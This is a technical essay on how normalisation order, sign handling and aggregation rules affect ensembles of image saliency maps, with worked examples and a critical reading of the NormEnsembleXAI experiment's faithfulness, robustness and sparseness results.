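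Quantus' *Getting Started* guide says that normalisation and the use of signed or unsigned scores can have "a significant impact" on the results. An experiment by Yeh and colleagues shows how much the signs can matter. They compared maps for a trained ResNet-50 with maps for a copy whose final layer they had randomised. The maps ought to differ, because the copy can no longer classify anything. The rank correlation for plain gradients was 0.17 with signs and 0.57 with absolute values, and for Integrated Gradients it was 0.18 and 0.61. Both methods therefore appear to pass the test if the signs are kept, but the correlations between absolute values cast serious doubt on that conclusion.

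### Doubts about the measures, and some replies

Every test that edits the image needs replacement pixels, and the choice of pixels can favour one kind of map. With a black baseline, deleting the black sheep that RISE highlighted would hardly change the photograph, so a map that correctly marks the sheep could score badly. Mahlau and Nolde want a baseline that contains no information but stays reasonably close to the training images. They use random noise with the mean and standard deviation of each colour channel, which meets the first condition better than the second.

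The choice of baseline also affects which method scores best. Walker and colleagues ranked three attribution methods for a ResNet101 network with the standard baselines and again with random ones. The two rankings correlated at only 0.50 for insertion and 0.37 for deletion, where 1 means perfect agreement. With infidelity, the best method also depends partly on how the test changes the input. Yeh and colleagues prove that plain gradients are optimal if the test makes tiny changes to single pixels, and that Integrated Gradients gets a perfect score if the test replaces the input with that method's baseline. Repeating the test with several baselines is a sensible precaution, as Decker and colleagues did with blurred pixels, zeros and the image mean.

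Images with pixels removed may look unlike the training data. The ROAR test addresses this by removing the highest-scoring pixels from every image in the dataset, retraining the network and measuring how much accuracy it loses. Many popular saliency methods did no better on this test than choosing pixels at random.

In *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, Cai, Ardoin and colleagues attribute part of that result to the signs of the scores. ROAR removes the highest signed scores first, so pixels with strongly negative scores remain. These pixels often lie on the object, and the retrained network learns to use them. In one experiment, they ranked the same Integrated Gradients maps by absolute value instead and removed 90% of the features. This gave the lowest accuracy, 6% below random removal, as one would expect if the method had found the relevant pixels.

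Negative scores on the object can be correct. Suppose a model's only two classes, "cat" and "dog", have equal logits, so each has a probability of 0.5. If a patch raises the logit for "cat" by 1 and the logit for "dog" by 2, the probability of "cat" falls to 0.27. The patch should therefore get a positive score if the map explains the "cat" logit, but a negative score if it explains the probability. The same choice arises when scoring the map. Xplique notes that papers use both logits and probabilities in these measures, and that switching between them changes which methods rank best.

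Retraining tests a different network from the one that produced the maps, and the new network may use information that the original ignored. Cai and colleagues propose keeping the top pixels instead of removing them, and retraining only the network's final classification layer. This stays closer to the original model and is about 100 times faster than full retraining, but the tested model still isn't quite the one that produced the maps.

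The pointing game doesn't use edited images, but it relies on a person's idea of where the evidence is, so Mahlau and Nolde leave it out. Yeh and colleagues built a case in which the evidence was not where a person would expect it. They put a picture of a bird or frog in one half of each image and a caption in the other, and trained one network to rely on the caption alone.

They then showed maps to 16 people and asked which half the network was using. People were right 47% of the time with plain gradients, no better than guessing, and 88% of the time with a map optimised for low infidelity. This supports infidelity as a measure, but the evidence is weaker than it looks, because the map was optimised using a test that changed exactly those two halves and so was bound to do well at telling them apart.

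## Does it matter whether normalisation comes before or after aggregation?

The order matters a lot for a mean. Normalising the component maps first changes how much each method contributes. Normalising only the finished mean rescales the scores but keeps the pixels in the same order, so it can't correct for one method dominating. Maximum and minimum rules are more sensitive, because even subtracting a different constant from each map can change which method supplies a pixel's score.

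### The algebra for a mean

Suppose each of $n$ component maps has its own constant $a_e$ to subtract and its own scale $s_e$ to divide by. Normalising first and then averaging gives

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_e \frac{\phi^e_j - a_e}{s_e} \;=\; \sum_e \frac{1}{n s_e}\,\phi^e_j \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_e \frac{a_e}{s_e}.$$

This is a weighted sum of the raw maps, minus a constant. Map $e$ has weight $1/(n s_e)$, so maps with larger scales get smaller weights. The constant doesn't depend on the pixel $j$, so it shifts every pixel by the same amount.

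Averaging first leaves only one map to normalise, the raw mean $m_j$, and only one pair of numbers to do it with. The result is $(m_j - a)/b$, which ranks the pixels exactly as the raw mean did. The eight-pixel example, with its gradient map A, activation map B and sparse map C, shows the difference:

| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standardise, then average | −0.14 | −0.54 | 0.28 | 1.12 | 0.12 | 0.40 | −0.23 | −1.03 |
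| Average, then standardise | −1.08 | −0.74 | −0.38 | 0.97 | 1.69 | 1.01 | −0.38 | −1.09 |

Pixel 5 is still first in the bottom row because B ranks it first and still has an effective weight of 90%. You can't see this weighting in the finished map, which has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 and so looks properly normalised.

The two orders rank the pixels identically if all the scales $s_e$ are equal, which is roughly the situation inside a SmoothGrad average.

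Centring the component maps changes only the constant in the formula, so it can't affect tests that rank signed scores, but it can change sparseness and signs. In the example, if each map is divided by its standard deviation, centring lowers the mean map by 0.49 at every pixel. This raises the number of negative pixels from two to four and the Gini index from 0.38 to 0.40. If software ranks the pixels by absolute value, centring also moves pixel 8 from fifth place to second, although its score is zero in both B and C.

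Published results agree with this. Mahlau and Nolde tested expected improvement, an aggregation rule from the search technique Bayesian optimisation. At extreme settings the rule reduces to the mean minus a constant, and its insertion and deletion scores converge to those of the mean. Hryniewska-Guzik and colleagues provide a more direct check, because their second-moment scaling is nearly the same as standardisation without the centring. With the mean, second-moment scaling and standardisation both scored 0.023 on pixel-flipping and 0.790 on the pointing game.

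There appears to be no published experiment that changes only the order while keeping the maps, normalisation and aggregation rule fixed, so the results here on order are derivations. For the mean, though, comparing an average of normalised maps with an unnormalised average also tests the order, because normalising the latter afterwards would not change its insertion and deletion scores. Mahlau and Nolde made this comparison with four normalisations. Min-max had the best insertion score, and the L1 and L2 norms had the best deletion scores. The raw mean was therefore not the best on either metric, and normalising it afterwards would not have changed that.

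### Maximum, minimum and largest absolute value

Normalising after one of these rules is no better than normalising after a mean. In the example, the raw maximum comes from B at six of the eight pixels, only because B has the largest numbers. The raw minimum has the opposite bias. B and C have no negative scores, so the minimum is either zero or one of A's tiny negative scores, and B's pattern disappears.

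Normalising first solves the problem of scale, but centring now matters. The maximum of the normalised scores is

$$\max_e \left(\frac{\phi^e_j}{s_e} - \frac{a_e}{s_e}\right),$$

and the term $a_e/s_e$ differs between methods, so it can't come out of the maximum as a constant. It acts as a handicap for each method. In the example, the handicaps under standardisation are 0 for A, 1.08 for B and 0.40 for C. The next table shows the pixels in order of their combined score, with every map divided by its standard deviation:

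| Rule | Without centring | With centring |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4, 6, 3, 5, 1, 7, 2, 8 | 4, 6, 3, 5, 1, 7, 2, 8 |
| Maximum | 4, 5, 6, 3, 1, 7, 2, 8 | 4, 5, 3, 6, 1, 7, 2, 8 |
| Minimum | 1, 3, 4, 6 and 7 tied, 2, 5, 8 | 4, 7, 3 and 6 tied, 2, 5, 1, 8 |
| Largest absolute value | 4, 5, 6, 3 and 8 tied, 1, 7, 2 | 4, 5, 3 and 8 tied, 1 and 6 tied, 2, 7 |

At pixel 7, the uncentred maximum comes from B (0.72). After centring, B's score is −0.36 and the maximum is A's score of zero. The ranking by minimum changes more, with pixel 1 dropping from a tie for first place to seventh. Pixels 1 and 6 tie when ranked by largest absolute value because B's scores of 0 and 6 are equally far from its mean of 3.

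The experiments by Hryniewska-Guzik and colleagues show the same contrast between the rules. With the minimum, standardisation scored 0.058 on pixel-flipping (lower is better) and 0.638 on the pointing game, while second-moment scaling scored 0.078 and 0.570. The maximum was much less sensitive to the choice of normalisation, scoring 0.022 on pixel-flipping with both methods, so that choice doesn't always matter in practice.

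### Absolute values and cancellation

Taking absolute values is another step whose place in the pipeline matters. If two maps score a pixel at +1 and −1, their average is 0, and the absolute value of that average is still 0. Taking absolute values first gives an average of 1. The scores 0.6, 0.3 and −0.9 behave in the same way:

| Step | Before averaging | After averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute values | 0.6 | 0 |
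| Squares | 0.42 | 0 |
| Setting negative scores to zero | 0.3 | 0 |

The best evidence comes from averaging maps within one method. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) introduced the ROAR retraining test in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They used it to compare SmoothGrad with SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the map for each noisy copy of the input before averaging, and with VarGrad, which takes the variance of the same maps. The table shows the retrained network's accuracy, in per cent, after 90% of the pixels are removed, where lower is better.

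| Map | Birdsnap (birds) | Food 101 |
|---|---|---|
| Single gradient map | 56.1 | 78.4 |
| SmoothGrad | 65.0 | 83.1 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 12.4 | 8.3 |
| VarGrad | 9.2 | 15.7 |
| Random pixels | 38.1 | 68.4 |

The network scored 66.7% on Birdsnap with all pixels intact, so removing the pixels that SmoothGrad ranked highest barely lowered the score. Squaring helps partly because it ranks pixels by the magnitude of their scores, ignoring sign, but this seems to explain only a small part of the gain. When Hooker and colleagues squared a single map without averaging, it did only slightly better than choosing pixels at random.

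A standard identity helps to explain the rest. If $g_1, \dots, g_n$ are a pixel's scores in the $n$ noisy maps, then

$$\underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i g_i^2}_{\text{square, then average}} \;=\; \underbrace{\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i g_i\Big)^2}_{\text{average, then square}} \;+\; \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}(g)}_{\text{VarGrad}}.$$

The difference between squaring before averaging and squaring after it is exactly VarGrad. VarGrad alone does about as well as SmoothGrad-Squared, so most of the useful information was probably in the variance, which is lost when averaging comes first. Testing the square of the average would have settled the matter, but Hooker and colleagues did not do so. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) uses the name SmoothGrad-Squared for the square of the average, so two papers can report results for "SmoothGrad-Squared" with opposite orders.

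Taking absolute values before aggregation can also make a map worse at distinguishing between classes. Grad-CAM sets negative values to zero only after adding up its weighted channels. In *Rethinking Positive Aggregation and Propagation of Gradients in Gradient-based Saliency Methods*, Khakzar, Baselizadeh and Navab (2020) took absolute values before the addition instead. The maps for an image's most likely and least likely classes should differ, and their correlation was 0.03 for ordinary Grad-CAM but 0.69 with absolute values. On photographs containing several kinds of object, the pointing-game score fell from 74.1 to 60.4. The altered maps clearly outlined every prominent object, whichever class they were supposed to explain.

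The two results are compatible because the signs mean different things. A pixel with a negative input gradient can still be important, whereas a negative channel in Grad-CAM is evidence against the class, and subtracting it separates "cat" from "dog". Smilkov and colleagues found that even for input gradients, whether to keep the sign depends on the data. Absolute values gave clearer pictures on ImageNet, where objects can be lighter or darker than their background. In MNIST the digits are always white, so a positive gradient does count in favour of the class. The decision to keep or discard the sign therefore has to come before averaging, separately for each component map, because averaging mixes the different kinds of sign and no later step can separate them.

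When the signs share a meaning, people disagree about whether cancellation is good. Hryniewska-Guzik and colleagues warn that it loses information, while *Beyond single-model XAI* counts it among the advantages of an average. Both have a point, since a score of 0 fairly summarises two methods that contradict each other but is also the result when both methods find nothing.

One way to keep the two cases apart is to average the positive and negative scores separately. *A matter of attitude* (2023) proposes splitting a single gradient map this way, and the idea also applies to ensembles. For the scores 0.6, 0.3 and −0.9, the positive and negative parts both average 0.3 in magnitude. Subtracting one from the other gives the ordinary mean of 0, and adding them gives the mean absolute value of 0.6.

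Another option is to measure the cancellation. *READ* (2026), a method for explaining video models, divides the size of the signed sum by the sum of the sizes:

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{\big|\sum_e \phi^e_j\big|}{\sum_e \big|\phi^e_j\big|}.$$

The scores 3 and −1 give an agreement ratio of $2/4 = 0.5$. *READ* multiplies the combined score by the square of this ratio, which reduces it to a quarter of its value. In *READ*, the sums run over parts of one network, but the formula also works for component maps. The maps must be on a common scale for the ratio to be meaningful. If two maps contradict each other completely but have scores of 100 and −1 because of their units, the ratio is 0.98.

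The same problem comes up in research on the internal parts of language models. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) estimate how much each component of a model, such as a neuron, affects its behaviour over many pairs of prompts. They define a component's true effect as the absolute value of its average effect, but their estimate averages the absolute values instead. This can overrate a component whose effects cancel out. They accept the risk because they then check the top candidates with a slower, exact method, which catches components they overrated but not ones they missed. Someone building an ensemble map has no exact method to check against, so choosing the order is harder.

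### Dropping negatives, pooling colours and ranking

Setting negative scores to zero before averaging means that one method's evidence against a pixel can no longer offset another's evidence for it. Rieger and Hansen did this in their ImageNet experiments. To check that it was safe, they compared individual methods with and without their negative scores and found a negligible difference, but that check doesn't cover the ensemble. Dropping negatives from a single map only ties the pixels at the bottom of the ranking, while dropping them before averaging can change which pixels rank highest.

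The same happens when scores are pooled over regions instead of methods. *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* (2026) drops negative patch scores, scales the rest to total one, and then adds them up for each object. Suppose one object has patches scoring 0.5, −0.4 and −0.1, and another has 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. Adding first gives totals of 0 and 0.4, so the second object scores higher. Dropping negatives first gives 0.5 and 0.4, so the first object scores higher. The paper reports that dropping negatives worked best of the options it tried, but the goal was to predict where people look, which is different from being faithful to the model.

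Colour channels raise a similar question, because a pixel's three scores can be combined into one before or after the methods are combined. Taking the mean of the channels works equally well at either point, but the order matters for the other rules that Tětková and colleagues consider, namely the maximum, the largest absolute value and the root mean square. Suppose that for one pixel, one method gives (0.9, 0, 0) for red, green and blue and another gives (0, 0.9, 0), while for a second pixel both give (0.6, 0, 0). Taking each method's maximum and then averaging gives 0.9 for the first pixel and 0.6 for the second. Averaging the methods and then taking the maximum gives 0.45 and 0.6, so the ranking reverses. Combining the channels first favours pixels that score highly in some channel under each method, even if the channels differ, whereas averaging the methods first favours pixels where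 the methods agree on the channel.

Replacing scores with ranks is useful only before averaging, because ranking the averaged map can't change the order of its pixels. In the eight-pixel example, ranking each map first and averaging the ranks (with tied pixels sharing their average rank) puts the pixels in the order 4, 7, 5 and 6 (tied), 3, 2, 1, 8. Pixel 7 rises from fifth in the raw mean to second because its score in C, though only 0.02, is the second highest in that map. Ranking removes every difference of scale, but it also turns tiny differences in score into whole ranks. Tětková and colleagues map the ranks onto a bell curve before averaging, which makes the gaps between them larger at the extremes and smaller in the middle.

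### When normalising first is the mistake

If the maps already share a meaningful unit, normalising them first discards real information. For example, *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (2026) proves that averaging several models' Integrated Gradients maps gives exactly the Integrated Gradients map of the averaged model, because differentiation and integration are both linear.

Suppose one model's map of a two-pixel image is (0.8, 0) and another's is (0, 0.2). Their mean is (0.4, 0.1), which correctly explains the averaged model. Scaling each map to a total of one before averaging gives (0.5, 0.5), which doesn't explain the averaged model or either of the original two.

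Comparing two classes can go wrong in the same way. To test whether a method could tell two objects apart, Smilkov and colleagues scaled the two class maps to between 0 and 1 and subtracted one from the other. Suppose the "cat" map runs from 0 to 0.8 and the "dog" map from 0 to 0.1, and a pixel scores 0.4 for "cat" and 0.08 for "dog". The raw difference of 0.32 favours "cat". After scaling, the scores are 0.5 and 0.8, so the difference of −0.3 favours "dog". This may be acceptable in a picture that shows where the evidence for each class is, but it would be wrong as a statement about which class the pixel supports more.

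*Global Saliency* (2019) averages saliency over many images to see whether a model relies on some unwanted feature. It sensibly averages the scores directly only if the method satisfies completeness, as Integrated Gradients does, and otherwise normalises them or uses ranks. The scores from an ensemble of different methods nearly always need normalising.

### Robustness with fixed and recomputed statistics

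The constants $a_e$ and $s_e$ can be fixed in advance, for example from a whole dataset, or recomputed for every image. The choice has little effect on how pixels rank within a single normalised map, but it can greatly affect robustness.

Let $\Phi(x)$ be the mean of the normalised maps for image $x$. Let $L_e$ be the Lipschitz constant of raw map $e$, the most it can change per unit of change in the image. With fixed statistics, the subtracted constants cancel when comparing two images, which leaves

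$$\frac{\lVert \Phi(x) - \Phi(y)\rVert}{\lVert x - y\rVert} \;\le\; \sum_e \frac{L_e}{n s_e}.$$

The ensemble's Lipschitz constant is therefore at most the weighted sum of the components' constants, with the same weights as before. Suppose one map has $L = 2$ and $s = 0.5$, and another has $L = 30$ and $s = 10$. Their terms are 2 and 1.5, so the limit is 3.5. The ensemble reaches it only if both maps change in the same direction at once. If they change at different pixels, the limit is $\sqrt{2^2 + 1.5^2} = 2.5$. Rieger and Hansen's results give some reason to expect this in practice, since image changes designed to manipulate Guided Backpropagation had much less effect on Layer-wise Relevance Propagation.

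With recomputed statistics, the scale $s$ itself depends on the image. Leaving out centring, the change in one normalised map is

$$\frac{\phi(x)}{s(x)} - \frac{\phi(y)}{s(y)} \;=\; \frac{\phi(x) - \phi(y)}{s(x)} \;+\; \frac{\phi(y)}{s(y)}\cdot\frac{s(y) - s(x)}{s(x)}.$$

The last term is new: the normalised map multiplied by the relative change in scale. A small change in $s$ therefore affects every pixel. If every score doubles, this term exactly offsets the other term. When $s$ is the root mean square, the new term is never larger than the other, so recomputing $s$ can at most double the limit.

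Min-max has no such protection. Suppose a 224 × 224 map scores half the pixels at 1 and the rest at 0. If one pixel rises from 1 to 1.25, recomputed min-max lowers the other 25,087 high scores to 0.8. The raw map changes by a Euclidean distance of 0.25, but the min-max map changes by about 32. Dividing by a recomputed root mean square instead gives a change of about 0.35.

The interquartile range can be just as fragile. If the score of pixel 7 in the sparse map C falls from 0.02 to 0.01, the interquartile range falls from 0.0125 to 0.01. Recomputing the statistics then raises the normalised score of C's peak from 71.6 to 89.5, although its raw score hasn't changed. With fixed statistics, only pixel 7's normalised score changes, from 1.2 to 0.4.

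Hryniewska-Guzik and colleagues attribute the poor robustness of median-IQR scaling to the median and interquartile range, which they say "are not smooth functions". This doesn't fit their formulas well, because they compute both statistics over the whole dataset, where altering one image would hardly change them. Quartiles also move no further than the scores do, so if no score in a map changes by more than 0.01, no quartile does. The size of the divisor is a more likely cause. C's interquartile range is about 24 times smaller than its standard deviation, so dividing by it instead makes C's term in the limit about 24 times larger, even if the statistics never change.

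## How did the choice change faithfulness, robustness and sparseness in the main comparison?

In the NormEnsembleXAI experiment, standardisation and second-moment scaling gave nearly the same results. Averaging maps scaled in either way produced ensemble maps that were more faithful and more robust than the typical component map, but less sparse. Median-IQR scaling produced ensemble maps that were less faithful and less robust, but sparser. This is probably because it gives a few sparse maps most of the weight, although nobody has published the figures that would confirm this.

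### The experiment and its results

Hryniewska-Guzik and colleagues used 500 photographs from ImageNet-S, a version of ImageNet that comes with outlines of the objects. There were ten photographs from each of 50 classes. The network was a ResNet-18 already trained on ImageNet, and the Captum library produced twelve component maps per photograph:

- six from gradient methods (plain saliency, Integrated Gradients, Gradient SHAP, Guided Backpropagation, Deconvolution and Input × Gradient);
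- five from perturbation methods (LIME, KernelSHAP, Occlusion, Shapley Value Sampling and Feature Ablation);
- one from Noise Tunnel.

Some of these methods, such as LIME and KernelSHAP, are near-duplicates, so an average counts some kinds of explanation more than once, even if every map has the same effective weight.

The experiment combined three normalisations with four aggregation rules and scored the twelve resulting ensembles on five measures. Arrows show whether lower or higher scores are better. The last row gives the average scores of the component maps on their own.

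| Normalisation | Aggregation | Pixel-flipping ↓ | Local Lipschitz ↓ | Sparseness ↑ | Random logit ↓ | Pointing game ↑ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standardisation | mean | 0.023 | 0.325 | 0.462 | 0.107 | 0.790 |
| | maximum | 0.022 | 0.207 | 0.359 | 0.590 | 0.670 |
| | minimum | 0.058 | 0.184 | 0.304 | 0.631 | 0.638 |
| | largest absolute value | 0.024 | 0.196 | 0.275 | 0.682 | 0.700 |
| Second-moment scaling | mean | 0.023 | 0.314 | 0.469 | 0.167 | 0.790 |
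| | maximum | 0.022 | 0.218 | 0.311 | 0.582 | 0.660 |
| | minimum | 0.078 | 0.189 | 0.364 | 0.599 | 0.570 |
| | largest absolute value | 0.023 | 0.201 | 0.276 | 0.658 | 0.680 |
| Median-IQR scaling | mean | 0.061 | 1.064 | 0.728 | 0.344 | 0.700 |
| | maximum | 0.064 | 0.862 | 0.778 | 0.480 | 0.750 |
| | minimum | 0.072 | 0.816 | 0.823 | 0.503 | 0.635 |
| | largest absolute value | 0.066 | 0.956 | 0.692 | 0.374 | 0.710 |
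| Component average | | 0.051 | 0.549 | 0.553 | 0.367 | 0.720 |

Standardising the maps and taking their mean lowers the pixel-flipping score from the component average of 0.051 to 0.023, and the Lipschitz estimate from 0.549 to 0.325. The random-logit and pointing-game scores also improve. Only sparseness gets worse, which is unsurprising because a mean is generally nonzero wherever any of the maps is. A map of Gaussian noise centred on zero has a Gini index of 0.41, so a map with an index of 0.462 is not very concentrated.

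With median-IQR scaling, the mean ensemble scores 0.061 on pixel-flipping, about 20% worse than the average of its twelve component methods. Its Lipschitz estimate is 1.064, nearly twice the component average. The ensembles built with the other three aggregation rules are also less faithful and less robust than the average component, though all four median-IQR ensembles are sparser.

The pixel-flipping scores are hard to interpret in absolute terms because the paper doesn't explain how it reduced each curve to one number. By default, Quantus ranks pixels by their signed scores and replaces them with black one at a time. Suppose the published number is the average class probability over the whole test, and the probability stays near 1 until it suddenly drops to near 0. A score of 0.023 would then mean that the drop came after about 1,150 of the 50,176 pixels, and a score of 0.061 that it came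 after about 3,060.

The component average is also a fairly weak baseline. Hryniewska-Guzik and colleagues report that at least one of the twelve methods beat the ensembles on every measure, although the best method varied by measure. They recommend the mean with standardisation or second-moment scaling as a balance across all five measures. The table supports that recommendation for someone who doesn't know which single method to trust.

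### How far to trust the numbers

The paper concludes that normalisation is an important part of combining explanations, but the experiment only compares three normalisations with each other, not with unnormalised maps. That comparison would have been interesting because LIME scores can be hundreds of times larger than Integrated Gradients scores for nearly the same explanation, so a few coarse maps might have dominated the mean of the unnormalised maps.

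There are no error bars either. The caption of the table with the component averages mentions standard deviations, but the table doesn't include them. The pointing-game scores give a rough idea of the uncertainty. Each is a share of images, and ten of the twelve ensemble scores are whole hundredths, as they would be for 100 images. The experiment set aside a fifth of its 500 photographs for testing, so the scores probably come from those 100. (The exceptions, 0.638 and 0.635, can't come from exactly 100 images, so a few images may have dropped out of those rows.)

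With 100 images, a pointing-game score of 0.79 has a standard error of about 0.04. Under the mean, median-IQR scaling scores 0.70 and the other two scalings score 0.79, a gap that could be chance. Under second-moment scaling, the mean scores 0.79 and the minimum scores 0.57, a gap too large to be chance. The pixel-flipping scores don't allow a similar calculation, but on them median-IQR scaling is 2.6 to 3 times worse than the alternatives under the mean, the maximum and the largest absolute value. Such a consistent gap is unlikely to be noise, though the three results aren't independent because they use the same component maps.

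The captions also say the results cover COCO, another collection of photographs with outlined objects, but the description of the experiment mentions only ImageNet-S. The paper doesn't explain which classes a network trained on ImageNet would be expected to recognise in COCO images. The whole hundredths suggest the scores come from ImageNet-S alone.

The experiment used only one network, ResNet-18, which is small. The effect of median-IQR scaling depends on how scores are distributed within each map, and that distribution depends on the network and on settings such as LIME's number of superpixels. The general pattern may well hold for other networks, though the effect will probably differ in size.

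### Normalisation matters most for robustness and sparseness

We can compare the influence of the normalisation and the aggregation rule by averaging the published scores over the four rules for each normalisation, and over the three normalisations for each rule. The next table shows the gap between the best and worst average in each case.

| Measure | Gap between normalisations | Gap between aggregation rules |
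|---|---|---|
| Pixel-flipping | 0.034 | 0.034 |
| Local Lipschitz | 0.70 | 0.17 |
| Sparseness | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| Random logit | 0.08 | 0.37 |
| Pointing game | 0.02 | 0.15 |

Normalisation matters three to four times as much as aggregation for robustness and sparseness, and the two matter equally for faithfulness. On all three measures, nearly all of the difference between normalisations is between median-IQR scaling and the other two. Aggregation matters more than normalisation for the random-logit test and the pointing game, which is the order Hryniewska-Guzik gave in a November 2024 talk, calling aggregation "a key factor" and normalisation "important as well".

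The table gives little support for another suggestion from the talk, that the minimum might be good for showing very salient regions. Under each normalisation, the minimum has the worst scores on both pixel-flipping and the pointing game. Its best result is a sparseness of 0.823 with median-IQR scaling, but sparseness is measured with the Gini index, which ignores signs. The few pixels that stand out in a minimum map may therefore be the most negative ones, which count against the class.

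### Why standardisation and second-moment scaling nearly tie

The two normalisations nearly tie because they divide by almost the same number in this experiment, and centring doesn't change the order of pixels in a mean map. Their matching scores of 0.023 on pixel-flipping are therefore nearly the same result and shouldn't count as separate evidence for each normalisation.

Dividing by the root mean square measured from zero, as Binder and colleagues do, could have separated the two. Plain saliency takes the absolute value of each gradient. If the gradients follow a bell curve around zero, the standard deviation of their absolute values is 60% of their root mean square. Relative to a signed map with a mean of zero, plain saliency would then have 40% less influence than under standardisation.

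When the maps are averaged, the two normalisations differ noticeably only on the random-logit test, where standardisation scores 0.107 and second-moment scaling 0.167. The similarity measure in this test depends on the average level of each map. Second-moment scaling does not centre the maps, so non-negative ones such as plain saliency raise the average level of the ensemble map for both classes, which makes the two ensemble maps look more alike. Standardisation's lower score is therefore weak evidence that it separates classes better.

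### Why the mean looks less robust than the maximum

The mean has the highest Lipschitz estimate under all three normalisations. With median-IQR normalisation, for example, its estimate is 1.064, against 0.956 for the largest absolute value. This is surprising because, when an image changes slightly, the changes in different component maps partly cancel in a mean, while the largest absolute value reflects the full change in whichever map has the largest score. Suppose one of twelve maps has much larger scores than the rest, and its score for a pixel changes by 1.2 while the others stay the same. The largest absolute value also changes by 1.2, but the mean changes by only 0.1.

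The evaluation software may have rescaled each finished map before measuring the change. Quantus does this by default for pixel-flipping but not for max-sensitivity, and Hryniewska-Guzik and colleagues don't report the setting they used for the Lipschitz estimate.

Rescaling would make the maximum look more robust because maximum maps have a large offset. If twelve standardised scores are unrelated and follow bell curves, the largest averages about 1.6, so nearly every pixel in the maximum map is positive. Dividing such a map by its largest score makes its changes look small. The offset would also lower the Gini index and make the maps for two classes look more alike. The maximum of the standardised maps has a lower Gini index than the mean (0.359 against 0.462) and a much higher random-logit score (0.590 against 0.107). The offset could therefore explain the differences on three of the five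 measures, and the maximum's apparent robustness may be partly an artefact.

The meaning of the 1.064 also depends on whether the software rescaled the maps. Without rescaling, the figure could simply reflect the large values that median-IQR scaling produces, such as the 71.6 in the eight-pixel example. With rescaling, a uniform increase in the scores would cancel out, so the ensemble map must be less stable relative to its own size. The high estimates for the mean suggest, but don't prove, that the software rescaled the maps.

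### Lack of smoothness is a poor explanation

Hryniewska-Guzik and colleagues say robustness was poor because the median and interquartile range are not smooth functions. But their formulas calculate both statistics over the whole dataset, so altering one photograph barely changes them.

A function can also be stable without being smooth. For example, $|x|$ has a corner at zero, but it never changes by more than $x$ does. The maximum, the minimum and the largest absolute value have similar corners where one component map overtakes another, while the mean has none. Yet all three rules have lower Lipschitz estimates than the mean, the opposite of what we would expect if corners caused poor robustness.

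Smoothness can't explain the other results either, because pixel-flipping and the Gini index score each map without comparing it with the map for an altered image. The worse faithfulness and higher sparseness of the median-IQR ensembles must have another cause, and it would be simpler if that cause also explained their poor robustness.

The explanation would be more plausible if the code, contrary to the formulas, recalculated the statistics for each altered photograph. Even then, the problem would be a small interquartile range, since a large one would change by only a small percentage.

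### Dividing by the interquartile range changes the weights

For the mean, the pixel-flipping score worsened from 0.023 to 0.061. Centring can't reorder the pixels, so if the component maps were the same in every row and the software ranked signed scores, the division must have caused the change by altering how much each map counts.

After median-IQR scaling, a component map has a standard deviation of

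$$\frac{\sigma_e}{\mathrm{IQR}_e},$$

which is about 0.74 for scores that follow a bell curve. For C, the sparse map in the eight-pixel example, it is 23.7. If an ensemble contained eleven bell-curve maps and one map like C, the sparse map would have an effective weight of 74%. With two such maps and ten bell-curve ones, the two would have 86% between them. LIME and KernelSHAP are obvious candidates for such a pair, because both can give most of an image scores at or near zero.

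The eight-pixel example also reproduces the published order for sparseness:

| | Mean of standardised maps | Average component | Mean of median-IQR maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-pixel example | 0.40 | 0.59 | 0.82 |
| Hryniewska-Guzik and colleagues | 0.462 | 0.553 | 0.728 |

In the example, the median-IQR mean is sparse because it is almost a copy of C, whose index is 0.86. The published figure may have a similar cause.

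If a few maps dominate the combined explanation, that would also explain why the aggregation rule matters less after median-IQR scaling. When one map has far larger scores than the rest, its peaks stand out most whether the rule takes the mean, the maximum or the largest absolute value. In the published results, the random-logit scores of these three rules range from 0.344 to 0.480 with median-IQR scaling, but from 0.107 to 0.682 with standardisation. The Gini indices are also closer in relative terms, ranging from 0.692 to 0.778 with median-IQR scaling and from 0.275 to 0.462 with standardisation.

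The change in weights could also explain the poor robustness, if the maps that gained weight are unstable. LIME and KernelSHAP hide random sets of superpixels, and Shapley Value Sampling adds features in random orders. Unless the software repeats the same random choices, running one of these methods twice on the same photograph gives two slightly different maps. These differences can produce a large Lipschitz estimate when the image has hardly changed.

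The drop in faithfulness may partly come from the pixel-flipping test. A superpixel map gives all the pixels in a patch the same score, so the test blackens one patch after another. With a fine-grained map, it blackens pixels scattered over the picture, which may disrupt the network's prediction sooner. If so, the increase from 0.023 to 0.061 would reflect both how coarse the dominant maps are and how well they identify the evidence.

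In *Recenzja rozprawy doktorskiej mgr inż. Weroniki Hryniewskiej-Guzik*, a review of the doctoral thesis that includes the NormEnsembleXAI paper, Grochowski (2024) asked how to choose the methods for an ensemble when one may differ greatly from the others, and when some produce negative scores and others don't. Median-IQR scaling makes that choice more important, because a method with an unusual distribution of scores can end up with most of the weight.

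### Experiments that would settle the cause

The quickest check would be to publish the standard deviation and interquartile range for each of the twelve methods. Their ratio would show which maps dominate the median-IQR ensemble. If the ratios were similar for all twelve, domination by sparse maps would be the wrong explanation. Correlating the ensemble map with each component map would be a second check.

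Several changes to the experiment would also help:

- **Remove the methods with the highest ratios.** If they are responsible, the median-IQR ensemble should become about as faithful and robust as the other two. All three normalisations need the same reduced set of methods for a fair comparison.
- **Fix the statistics.** Calculate each median and interquartile range once, then use the same values for the original and altered photographs. If recalculation caused the poor robustness, the Lipschitz estimate of 1.064 should fall sharply. If a few unstable maps caused it, the estimate should stay high.
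- **Fix the random choices.** Reusing the same random masks and feature orders for each altered photograph would show how much of the 1.064 comes from sampling.
- **Swap the divisors.** Subtract the median but divide by the standard deviation, then subtract nothing and divide by the interquartile range. Under the mean, only the second version should reproduce the poor pixel-flipping score.
- **Aggregate with the median.** The talk lists the median as a further aggregation rule. Taking the median across methods limits the influence of a single extreme map. In the eight-pixel example, the median-IQR scores for pixel 4 are 0, 0.67 and 71.60, so their median is 0.67, while their mean is 24.09.

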